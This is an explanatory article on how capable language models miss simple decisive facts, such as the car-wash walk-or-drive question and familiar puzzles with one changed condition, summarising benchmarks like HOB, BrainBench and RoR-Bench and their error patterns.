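# How Capable Language Models Miss Basic Rules and Facts That Change the Answer

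## What these errors are

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes get an easy question wrong because they do not act on one simple fact that settles it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes the standard example. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

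Programs of the same general kind do research mathematics. In October 2026, models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how waves focus. Roughly, the conjecture is that the most extreme focusing can last only briefly, so at a typical moment waves focus far less than in the worst case. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (Zhang, 2026), the model produced the proof on 18 October, and a version that a computer can check step by step followed the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

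The assistants that failed in February are older than the model behind the proof, so these cases don't show a single system both failing and producing the proof. But the gap in time is smaller than it looks. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as they stood in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right action only 47% of the time on questions built like the car-wash one.

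### The decisive fact

A decisive fact is a simple rule or fact that changes which answer is correct. For example, "walk" is sensible advice for a trip of 50 meters unless a decisive fact makes walking useless.

These errors usually also involve a salient cue and a hidden constraint. A salient cue is a prominent detail that suggests an answer, here the short distance. A hidden constraint is a requirement that the question does not state but that any workable answer must meet. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary practical advice often involves both. For example, the nearest pharmacy may be unable to fill the prescription, and the cheap copy shop may be unable to certify the document.

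The decisive fact can also be stated plainly in the question, as when someone changes one condition of a well-known riddle so that the usual solution no longer works. Or it can be a rule of elementary logic, such as the rule that if A is the same person as B, then B is the same person as A. In all these cases, the fact is ordinary and the step from it to the answer is short, which excludes many other mistakes. A model that gets a middle digit wrong in a long multiplication has made an error, but no single fact would have corrected it. Failing to supply the date of an obscure treaty does not count either, because that question is not easy.

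### Three causes of the same wrong answer

A wrong answer does not reveal its own cause, and at least three different faults can end in "walk".

The model may lack the fact. This is hard to believe for cars and car washes, but quite likely for the copy shop, since the rules on who may certify a document vary from place to place. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), cites studies in which models lacked even basic knowledge of the size, weight or softness of everyday objects.

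Alternatively, the model has the fact and does not use it. For a program, "having" a fact can only mean producing it when asked directly, or acting on it when the same question is put differently. The car wash question provides good evidence of this. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in anywhere from none to all of 20 trials, depending on the instructions that surrounded an unchanged question. A model with no idea that the car must be there could hardly do that. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich collected a more striking answer from the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, which included the remark that driving might make sense if the car had to go into an automatic wash, and then chose walking. This is weaker evidence, because the reasons a model writes beside its answer are not a reliable trace of the computation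 that produced the answer.

Song and colleagues describe a broader version of the same fault, in which a model can handle each of two facts separately but still fail on a question that requires combining them. They call this a failure of compositional reasoning.

Finally, the model may misread the question and give a reasonable answer to a different one. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would be fine if the car were already there. Classifying this as a misreading or as an unused fact is partly subjective, since the car's location isn't given in the question and the model has to infer it.

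Asking a model for a fact by itself distinguishes a fact the model lacks from one it has but does not use. Adding the fact to the original question does not, because that should help in both cases. If a model correctly answers that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there, but still recommends walking, the knowledge was available and something else went wrong. Errors of this kind make up most of what is puzzling about capable models, since it is unsurprising when a program fails because it lacks information.

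### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first fit this function to an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. This process gives the model both facts and associations, presumably including one between short distances and advice to walk.

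A later stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kind more probable. In one common form, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's judgments of which answer they prefer. In another, a program scores the answers, for instance by running code to see whether it works. Mathematics suits automatic checking because mathematicians can break a proof into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one, as Konstantin Kakaes explains in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

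Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. A language model trained to do this is called a reasoning model. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including these steps, so a sentence such as "the car has to be there" can influence the final choice if it appears early on. The model can still answer correctly without writing that sentence, but then the written steps haven't helped.

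Chance also affects the answer. The software that runs a model usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the most probable token. If the answer depends on one token, with "walk" at 70% and "drive" at 30%, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, the setting that Li and colleagues used where they could, "walk" rises to about 77%. At zero, the software always picks "walk", so even a model that only slightly favors walking looks completely certain.

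One answer from a model is weak evidence of what it usually does. Ten answers to the same question are better evidence, but they can also mislead. A model with a one-in-five chance of answering correctly will get all ten wrong in about 11% of such tests.

### Systematic and random error

A systematic error recurs in a predictable direction across repeated samples, different wordings or different models, whereas a random error appears on some attempts and not others. Both kinds can produce the same average score.

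Take two imaginary models that each answer the same ten questions five times.

| Run | Model A is wrong on | Model B is wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | questions 3 and 7 | questions 4 and 9 |
| 2 | questions 3 and 7 | questions 1 and 6 |
| 3 | questions 3 and 7 | questions 3 and 10 |
| 4 | questions 3 and 7 | questions 2 and 7 |
| 5 | questions 3 and 7 | questions 5 and 8 |

Both models score 80% in every run. But anyone who asks Model B each question five times and takes the most common answer will get all ten right, because B misses each question only once. Doing the same with Model A still gives eight out of ten, however many runs one adds. (The table is tidier than life. If B had an independent 20% chance of error on each question in each run, some errors would coincide, and a vote over five runs would still get about 6% of the questions wrong.)

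Model A looks better on consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every repeated run. A scores 80% and B scores zero. A user who asks once and acts on the answer runs the same average risk with either model. But all of A's errors fall on the same two questions, and if those are about medication, asking again will not reveal the problem.

Real models show both patterns. Wunderlich asked each of 53 models the car-wash question ten times. Of these, 33 never chose driving, five always did, and 15 varied, including GPT-5, which answered correctly seven times, and Kimi K2.5, which did so five times. GPT-5's three failures are random in the sense that nobody could predict which runs would go wrong. They may still be part of a systematic error if short distances also bias the model toward walking in other questions and wordings. This test cannot show whether they are,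 because it uses one question with only one possible wrong answer.

### Minimal pairs

Researchers can learn more from a minimal pair, which is two versions of a question that differ by one small edit that reverses the correct answer. Suppose the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card instead of to wash the car. The distance and the two options are the same, but the car can now stay at home, so walking is right. A model that recommends driving in both versions has answered the original question correctly without showing that it took account of why driving was right. One model in Wunderlich's test chose driving for an irrelevant reason, that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. The edit can be as small as a single word. In one pair that Li and colleagues built, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns an object too heavy to carry into one a person can take on foot. Pairs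 also help to distinguish systematic errors from guesses, because a model that guessed at random would get both versions wrong as often as it got both right. Across ten models and 100 pairs, going by the answer each model gave most often, Li and colleagues found only one case with both versions wrong, which indicates that the models were not guessing when they failed.

### Where the errors fit among reasoning failures

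Missed facts are one part of a larger field. Song and colleagues sort the failures of language models into three types.

Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and appear across many kinds of task. The survey's examples include weak inhibitory control, which in psychology means difficulty holding back a habitual response when the situation calls for a different one. Another is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Application-specific limitations affect particular domains, such as inferring what other people believe or planning a robot's movements. Robustness issues are cases where a model performs well until someone changes an unimportant detail, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question or the names of the characters in a word problem.

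The car-wash error fits best under fundamental failures. The model gives the habitual response to a short distance, which is to walk, even though the situation calls for something else. Domain also matters, because a decisive fact in medicine or physics may be simple only to someone with the training. Song and colleagues report that when a problem becomes complex, models often fail to apply scientific skills they have.

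Robustness is less directly relevant. Most of the robustness tests in the survey measure whether a model keeps its answer after a change that shouldn't affect it, whereas a minimal pair changes a detail that should change the answer. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a program that always answered "drive" would be perfectly robust to rewording but would fail the gift-card version.

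The three types also overlap. The survey classes cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first, as fundamental failures that show up as robustness problems. That is reasonable if "fundamental" describes where an error comes from and "robustness" describes how it comes to light. Calling an error fundamental is then a hypothesis about its cause, and the support for it varies. The support is fairly good for the reversal curse: researchers observed it in models that learn by predicting the next token, and later work found that it did not affect BERT, an older language model with a different design. For many other failures, the survey acknowledges that the analysis of causes is incomplete, and much of its evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and o1, which are well behind those of late 2026. If an error disappears in a newer model with the same basic design, the design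 alone cannot have caused it.

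## Requirements the question leaves unstated

People who ask for advice leave out most of what they need because they expect the listener to fill it in. Someone who wants their car washed doesn't mention that the car has to be there. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI agents that carry out instructions, gives the example of a user who asks for a phone's Do Not Disturb setting during a medical appointment but may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through.

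A correct answer to the car-wash question starts from the goal, a clean car. That goal requires the car to be at the car wash, which the question doesn't state. Only driving gets the car there, so the 50-meter distance, though prominent, doesn't matter.

The wrong answers are based on the distance and leave out the car. Those that Wunderlich collected compare two ways for a person to travel 50 meters and favor walking because it is efficient, saves fuel and is better for the environment. These reasons are correct for the person's trip, but the trip is only a step toward the goal, and making it on foot achieves nothing because the car stays behind.

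*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that some commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked the question to the "frame problem", which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The commenters used the term loosely to mean the difficulty of identifying which unstated facts matter. The car wash also has to be open, and the car needs fuel, but a good answer can skip both because neither affects the choice between walking and driving.

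### One question, 53 models

In February 2026 Opper AI, which sells access to many models through a single gateway, asked 53 models the question. Wunderlich, who wrote up the test, gave them no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning in a separate field. On a single run, 11 models chose driving and 42 chose walking. He then ran every model ten more times. The five that answered correctly every time were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite).

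Driving was the answer in 21% of runs in the first round and 20% (106 of 530) in the second, but the results for individual models changed much more. Perplexity's Sonar was right in its single first-round run, then wrong in all ten second-round runs, where it used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. GLM-4.7 was wrong in the first round and right in six of its ten runs in the second.

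The ranking does not follow general ability either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, had a perfect score, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro got four out of ten. GPT-5 was usually right, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were. One question with two possible answers is a poor way to rank models, since a model that generally favors cars would look like a careful reasoner.

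A vendor ran this test, and the write-up ends by recommending the vendor's own tools for adding context to prompts. Poor results from models without such tools are good for its business. The list of models also reflects what the gateway offers: it includes old models such as GPT-4o and counts "Gemini 2.5 Pro EU" separately from Gemini 2.5 Pro. So 42 out of 53 is not the failure rate of leading models at the time. On the other hand, the company published the data from every run, and anyone can repeat a test that consists of one short question. (It also put the question to 10,000 people, whose answers belong with the other human baselines.)

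Repeating the test now would reveal less, because the question is famous. On a later page where Opper collects several models' answers to it, one model justifies driving partly by noting that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 "pass the test". Its answer has numbered citations, so it may have found the published results through a web search rather than in its training data, but either way it had information beyond the question itself.

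### How distance enters the decision

Counting right and wrong answers shows how often a model fails, but not how the distance affects its choice. Li and colleagues measured this in seven open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download and run: five Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. They did not let the model write a reply. They started the reply for it with the word "Final:" and read off the probabilities it then gave to the answers "walk" and "drive". From these they computed a score:

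$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

The score is zero if both answers are equally likely, positive if walking is more likely, and negative if driving is. Each 2.3-point increase multiplies the odds of walking by ten. With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models were more likely to answer walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2, or odds of about nine to one for walking, to +13.8, or about a million to one.

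The researchers then varied the distance *d* over 14 values from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As a control, they did the same for someone who wants to get coffee from a coffee shop. Distance is a good reason to walk or drive to a coffee shop, so that score should start above zero and fall as the shop gets farther away. At the car wash, driving is right at any distance. If the constraint governed the decision, a model would favor driving as strongly at 10 meters as at 10 kilometers, and the graph would be a flat line below zero:

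$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) = -c \quad \text{for every } d$$

None of the seven models produced a flat line. In each, the car-wash curve had roughly the shape of the coffee-shop curve, but lower:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) - k$$

Here *k* is the average gap between the curves. The correlation between them, which measures how closely their shapes match, was between 0.80 and 0.97. So the models responded to the goal, but washing the car only added a limited amount of evidence for driving to the evidence from distance, which outweighed it when the distance was short.

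| Model | Coffee-shop score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average gap *k* | Shortest tested distance favoring driving: coffee shop | Shortest tested distance favoring driving: car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
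| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 2.0 | none up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B favored walking to get the car washed at every tested distance up to 1 kilometer and switched to driving at 2 kilometers. Driving is ordinary advice for many errands at that distance, so the switch doesn't show that the model had accounted for the need to bring the car.

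GPT-OSS-120B, the apparent exception, favored driving at every distance because its initial preference for walking was weak. Even when the goal was coffee 10 meters away, it favored walking by only about 2.5 to one, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to change its answer. Its gap of 2.5 is about the same as that of Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong, and only a quarter of Qwen3-4B's. Qwen3-4B responded far more strongly to the goal but still got the answer wrong because it started with a much stronger preference for walking.

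A flat line may be too strict a standard. At 100 kilometers there are two good reasons to drive instead of one, so a model that fully respected the constraint might still become more confident in driving as the distance grew. By that standard, GPT-OSS-120B's car-wash curve is fine. Its other results are harder to defend. When Li and colleagues ran the same test with a driver who has to get a flat tire replaced at a nearby tire shop, the gap shrank to 0.5, and GPT-OSS-120B favored walking at 10 meters. In Wunderlich's test, which required a written answer, it chose driving in only one of ten runs.

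That last result also shows a limit of the method. The score measures the model's preference before it writes any reasoning, and its written answer can be the opposite. The two tests also used different wording and distances, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

The researchers also deleted or replaced parts of the question. In 20 of 21 comparisons, changing the distance phrase moved the score more than changing the goal phrase did. The ratio between the two effects ranged from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and the replacement. One replacement put the car wash 100 kilometers away, which would probably have a large effect, so Li and colleagues treat these ratios only as a rough ranking.

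A constraint can outweigh a cue. With six of the models, the team also varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, and how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase home. The scores again followed the cue, but five of the six models rejected the cheaper shop at every price, and four of the six made the right choice about the heavy purchase at every distance. The same additive pattern can therefore produce reliable answers when the constraint has enough weight.

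### Which requirements models miss

To find out which constraints have that effect, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. Each main scenario combines a cue (something is close, fast or cheap, or has a name that sounds suitable) with one of five kinds of hidden constraint. Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times, and another model graded the replies. On the 142 main scenarios, where the constraint applies, the models averaged 84.2% accuracy.

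| Constraint | What goes wrong if a model misses it | Mean accuracy | Range across 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the object is not at the destination, as with the car at the car wash | 61.5% | 29.4–91.1% |
| Capability | the chosen means cannot do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% | 70.0–100% |
| Validity | a precondition fails, such as driving on a flat tire | 93.3% | 84.1–96.9% |
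| Scope | the place does not offer the service, such as tire repair at a gas station | 83.9% | 73.9–92.6% |
| Procedural | a step or time is wrong, such as going to a store that has closed | 81.7% | 72.9–90.0% |

Presence was the weakest category for 12 of the 14 models. Of the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on procedural constraints, and Grok 4.2 did slightly worse on scope than on presence. Because the car-wash question tests a presence constraint, its results make hidden constraints in general look harder for models than they are.

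Presence may be harder because the question gives no hint that the object has to move. A question about taking a sofa home is already about moving the sofa, whereas the car-wash question appears to be about moving a person. HOB was not designed to test this explanation, and it pairs presence scenarios only with cues about closeness or speed, which could account for part of the difference. Still, the same team again found that models did worst on presence in CORE-100, a more tightly controlled set of paired questions.

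Accuracy also rose as the cue got weaker. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the cue, it averaged 70.0% with the strong version, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. This fits the distance curves, but it is not evidence that models account for the constraint more often when the cue is weak. In one scenario, the weak version puts the car wash two miles away, so a model that didn't account for the car at all would also recommend driving.

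The models were inconsistent across runs. They answered 69.3% of the main scenarios correctly in all ten runs, about 15 points below their average accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B had an average accuracy of 75.4% but answered only 48.6% of the scenarios correctly every time.

Models may have reached some correct answers without taking the constraint into account. Accuracy was lower, at 73.9%, on the 141 rewritten scenarios in which the constraint no longer applied, so models often chose the more demanding option when it was unnecessary. These rewrites usually changed much more than one fact, so the comparison is rough. The grader, Qwen3-32B, was also one of the models under test, and two people who regraded 300 replies agreed with it about 90% of the time. Grading errors at that rate could easily change the ranking of models a few points apart, but they are unlikely to explain the gap of 20 points or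 more between presence and every other category.

### A wider set of traps

HOB covers practical choices with one unstated requirement. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) covers more kinds of problem with fewer questions. It has 100 brainteasers, five in each of 20 categories, which are based partly on failures reported in earlier tests, including the Opper AI test and SimpleBench. The "implicit physical constraint" category includes questions about whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, and whether to walk or sail to a repair dock when the boat needs repairs. Other categories cover broken devices, hidden false premises, negation, sarcasm and exponential growth.

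Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tested in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason at length before answering, scored highest, at 80.3%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both from 2024, tied for last at 39.7%. The two hardest categories, at 40.0% each, were implicit physical constraints and "wrong vantage point", where what must be observed is not visible from the assumed position. The easiest was exponential growth, at 95.0%. Tang suggests that the models' training data includes many classic examples of it, such as the lily pads that double every day.

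The 40% average for physical constraints includes zeros from both older models. The other six averaged about 53%, and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking reached 73%. Even 73% is well short of reliable. These results match HOB's finding that models most often miss the requirement that an object be present.

BrainBench also reports consistency, the share of questions a model answered correctly in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had a consistency of 74.0%, close to its accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.3% but a consistency of 58.0%. GPT-5.4 was less accurate than Haiku, at 70.7%, but more consistent, at 63.0%.

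The number of runs behind these figures is uncertain. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results table counts 300 answers per model, which means three runs of 100 questions. The category scores also fit three runs, since they are multiples of one fifteenth, which is what five questions asked three times would produce. The difference matters because a model is more likely to be consistent over three runs than over ten. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly has a 73% chance of getting it right in all three runs, but only a 35% chance in all ten.

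Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but accuracy in some categories rose or fell by much more. GPT-5.4 gained 13.3 points on both implicit physical constraints and questions that depend on a word's exact scope, while Opus lost 6.7 and 20.0 points respectively. Tang interprets the losses as "overthinking", in which further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct first answer. The data are too limited to establish this. If each category has 15 answers per model, a change of 6.7 points is one answer, and even the largest loss, 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on naive physics, is four.

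With only five questions per category, one badly written question can change a category's score by up to 20 points, so the ranking of categories is also fragile. Every model failed the same three of the 100 questions in every run. The models may have blind spots there, or the answer key may be wrong. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test them on people.

### Noticing the requirement and still getting it wrong

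A model can also mention the decisive fact and then give an answer that conflicts with it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* scored the recommendation and the mention of the fact separately. In one set of 20 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the car-wash question together with a long prompt from a commercial product. In two trials it gave the right recommendation, to drive, and mentioned that the car had to be there. In five it mentioned this requirement but didn't recommend driving, and in four it recommended driving without mentioning the requirement. The scoring program searched for set phrases, so it may have missed reasons worded differently. When a short prompt asking for structured reasoning replaced the long one, the same model recommended driving and mentioned the requirement in all 100 trials.

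Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied this on a larger scale with 1,145 requests involving plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 meters under water. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation, but the right response is to point out that the plan won't work. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. These scores do not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong reasoning model had failed and rewrote those it passed to make the problem harder to spot.

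Requests with a missing prerequisite, such as the slotted spoon, had the lowest average score, at 22%. Those in an unsuitable setting, such as the lighter, averaged 23%. Missing prerequisites were Claude Opus 4.7's worst category, at 30.3%, but GPT-5.5's best, at 52.8%.

Some models often recognized the problem and went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in 44.0% of its replies, more often than it avoided the trap (27.1%), and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5%. Wu and colleagues took replies of this kind from four models and asked again about the underlying fact, without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new replies identified the problem correctly. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and the task suppresses it. That is reasonable for these replies, but all of them had already shown some awareness of the problem. The experiment provides little evidence about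 replies that never mention it, which were the more common failure in ten of the 12 models.

### Stating the requirement, or having to ask for it

Models sometimes miss a requirement even when the prompt states it, which suggests that failing to infer requirements is not the only cause of these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested four models on 500 everyday two-option questions whose prompts state the decisive constraint. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek-chat 36.4%. At least one model failed on 211 of the questions. In some cases, the models followed a prominent association even though the prompt contained the fact that ruled it out. These questions differ from HOB's, so the error rates cannot show how much stating a constraint helps.

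Other requirements can't be inferred. Common sense is enough to work out that a car has to be at the car wash, but not to work out a particular client's rules. *FDE-Gym* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks in which they build a system for a client and can question the people involved. When given the rules, the three leading models each completed between 11 and 13 of 20 tasks. When they had to discover the rules themselves, they each completed between one and seven, even though they asked more questions (11 to 13 per task, up from 4 to 7). Those questions counted against their scores, which explains part of the drop, and the rest came from building worse systems.

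## Familiar problems with one condition changed

A model can answer a question wrongly even when the question plainly states the decisive fact, if the rest of it reads like a famous problem. The resemblance is the salient cue, and the model gives the famous problem's solution without accounting for the changed condition.

People make the same mistake. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect: keeping to a familiar solution after the problem has changed so that it no longer fits. The classic demonstration is Abraham Luchins's series of water-jug problems, which Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, cite as a precedent for similar behavior in language models. In one of these problems, a person has jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and must measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off the first jug once and the third jug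 twice:

$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

People solve several problems with the same method, then get one with jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The practiced method gives 42. The solution is simply 28 − 3, but many people who have practiced the method don't find it.

Luchins's subjects picked up the habit within minutes. A language model presumably gets it from training data in which a famous puzzle appears many times with the same solution. Haq and colleagues tested whether three older models would also pick it up quickly, by showing them long sums before sums that have a shortcut. In five of six comparisons, accuracy on the shortcut sums stayed the same or rose, but each comparison used only six sums.

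### One word in a boat problem

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, give an example in which a single word is enough. In the original problem, a boat that moves at 15 km/h in still water spends 8 hours traveling downstream from A to B, and the river flows at 3 km/h. How long does the boat take to return? The current helps on the way out and hinders on the way back:

$$\text{distance} = (15 + 3) \times 8 = 144 \text{ km}, \qquad \text{return time} = \frac{144}{15 - 3} = 12 \text{ hours}$$

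The altered version replaces "traveling" with "drifting". A drifting boat moves only as fast as the water, so it covers much less distance:

$$\text{distance} = 3 \times 8 = 24 \text{ km}, \qquad \text{return time} = \frac{24}{15 - 3} = 2 \text{ hours}$$

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, answered 12 hours. It gave the boat a downstream speed of 18 km/h, worked out a distance of 144 km and divided by 12. The arithmetic is correct, but each line is the same as in the solution to the original problem. o1 made the same mistake when "floating" replaced "drifting". It detected the difference when the sentence used both words, so it probably had the knowledge that a drifting boat moves with the current.

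### How far scores fall

Yan and colleagues built RoR-Bench to test models on problems like the boat problem. It has 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, most at elementary-school level, and 57 pairs with images. The annotators chose well-known problems that leading models could solve, then changed as few words as possible to make each problem require a different method.

On the text problems, o1's score fell from 86.1% on the originals to 29.9% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. The paper's headline figure of a 60% loss is in percentage points. Relative to the original scores, the drop was about 65% for o1 and about 74% for DeepSeek-R1.

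The original scores are high partly because the annotators selected problems that models could solve, but that does not explain the low scores on the altered versions. Those low scores are only partly due to the 32 altered problems that have no solution. Models rarely pointed this out (o1 did so 14% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 3%), but even without those problems, o1 scores only about 34% and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

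Most of these errors were also consistent. Each model tried every problem five times, and o1 was wrong all five times on 57% of the altered problems. The grader, GPT-4o, was prone to the same error. Unless the researchers told it not to question the reference answers, it disputed the altered problems instead of grading the answers.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop when it tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The best model came close to a perfect score on the originals. Three people graded the answers to the altered versions from the six closed models, which are not available for download.

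| Model | Correct out of 149 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |

The five open-weight models scored between 22% (Mistral) and 50% (Qwen). According to the abstract, models do significantly worse than people on the altered puzzles, but the paper has no scores for people who tried to solve them. Its "human" figures are the marks that human graders gave the models.

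Some of the puzzles also have debatable answers. In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, which must be dead. The altered version changes three years to three days and puts a "fireplace of raging fires" in the first room, which the answer key lists as the safest. A reader could reasonably disagree with the key, but GPT, Gemini and Claude all chose the lions on the grounds that three days without food would leave them dead or harmless. That claim is false even if the key is wrong about the fireplace.

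Both tests used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so these scores do not apply to models from late 2026.

### Locating the faulty step

Another of the altered puzzles puts an ant on each corner of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight equally likely patterns, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants walk clockwise, so the chance is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4.

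Mukhopadhyay and colleagues devised a way to find where such an answer goes wrong. It splits each reasoning step into a premise and a conclusion, then classifies the step by which of the two is at fault.

| Category | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | right | right |
| Deductive failure | right | wrong |
| Compounded failure | wrong | wrong |
| Fortuitous correctness | wrong | right |
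| Declarative statement | restates a clue or earlier finding | none |

The scheme also records why a premise is wrong. The premise may misrepresent the puzzle's evidence, rest on too little evidence, add an unsupported assumption, carry over an earlier error, or state an assumption that the model derived incorrectly. A conclusion can be wrong because the premise was wrong, because the model failed to rule out an option, or because of another logical fallacy.

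In the ants puzzle, the premise that each ant has two choices misstates the information given, and the wrong answer of 3/4 follows from it. o1 made the same kind of error in the boat problem, where it started from the wrong speed but made no mistakes after that.

The researchers applied the scheme only to the open-weight models, using 50 chains of reasoning. Between 46% and 51% of steps were sound, and roughly 25% to 35% were deductive or compounded failures. The most common fault in a premise was insufficient evidence. GPT-4o sorted the steps at scale and agreed with human annotators 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The scheme has no category for copying the original puzzle's solution, so it cannot show how often copying caused the failures.

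### Evidence that models recall the original

Models might score low on altered puzzles because the altered versions are confusing, rather than because the models are recalling the originals. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by giving models the same easy problem in familiar and unfamiliar wording.

One test set consists of 97 well-known puzzles, each made trivial by a small edit. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The question is whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon maroon.

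OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer to the easy version for a bad reason. It worked through the argument that proves the original impossible, found that the argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. But the failure of that argument does not prove that an all-maroon island is possible, and o1's solution never includes the simple pairing.

For 64 of the trivial puzzles, the researchers also produced a version with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when fans of two different teams meet. These are the scores of five of the nine models:

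| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better in the new setting. They could often handle the easy logic, but wording that resembled the original puzzles lowered their accuracy. Some of the gain may have come from clearer questions, since two language models wrote the new versions before the researchers checked them. The effect was also much smaller in some models than in others, amounting to about three puzzles out of 64 for o3.

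The solutions provide more direct evidence. People read o1's answers to all 97 trivial puzzles and found material left over from the original puzzle in 38. Of those 38, 22 were wrong and nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution. For GPT-4o, the figures were 76 and 31.

Recall also affects questions about images. RoR-Bench includes famous optical illusions with an altered question or picture. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91% on the originals to 18% on the altered versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 63% to 38%. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models were much more likely to identify the illusion in their answers. Recognizing an illusion helps when the picture is the standard one, but here it may have distracted the models from what the picture showed.

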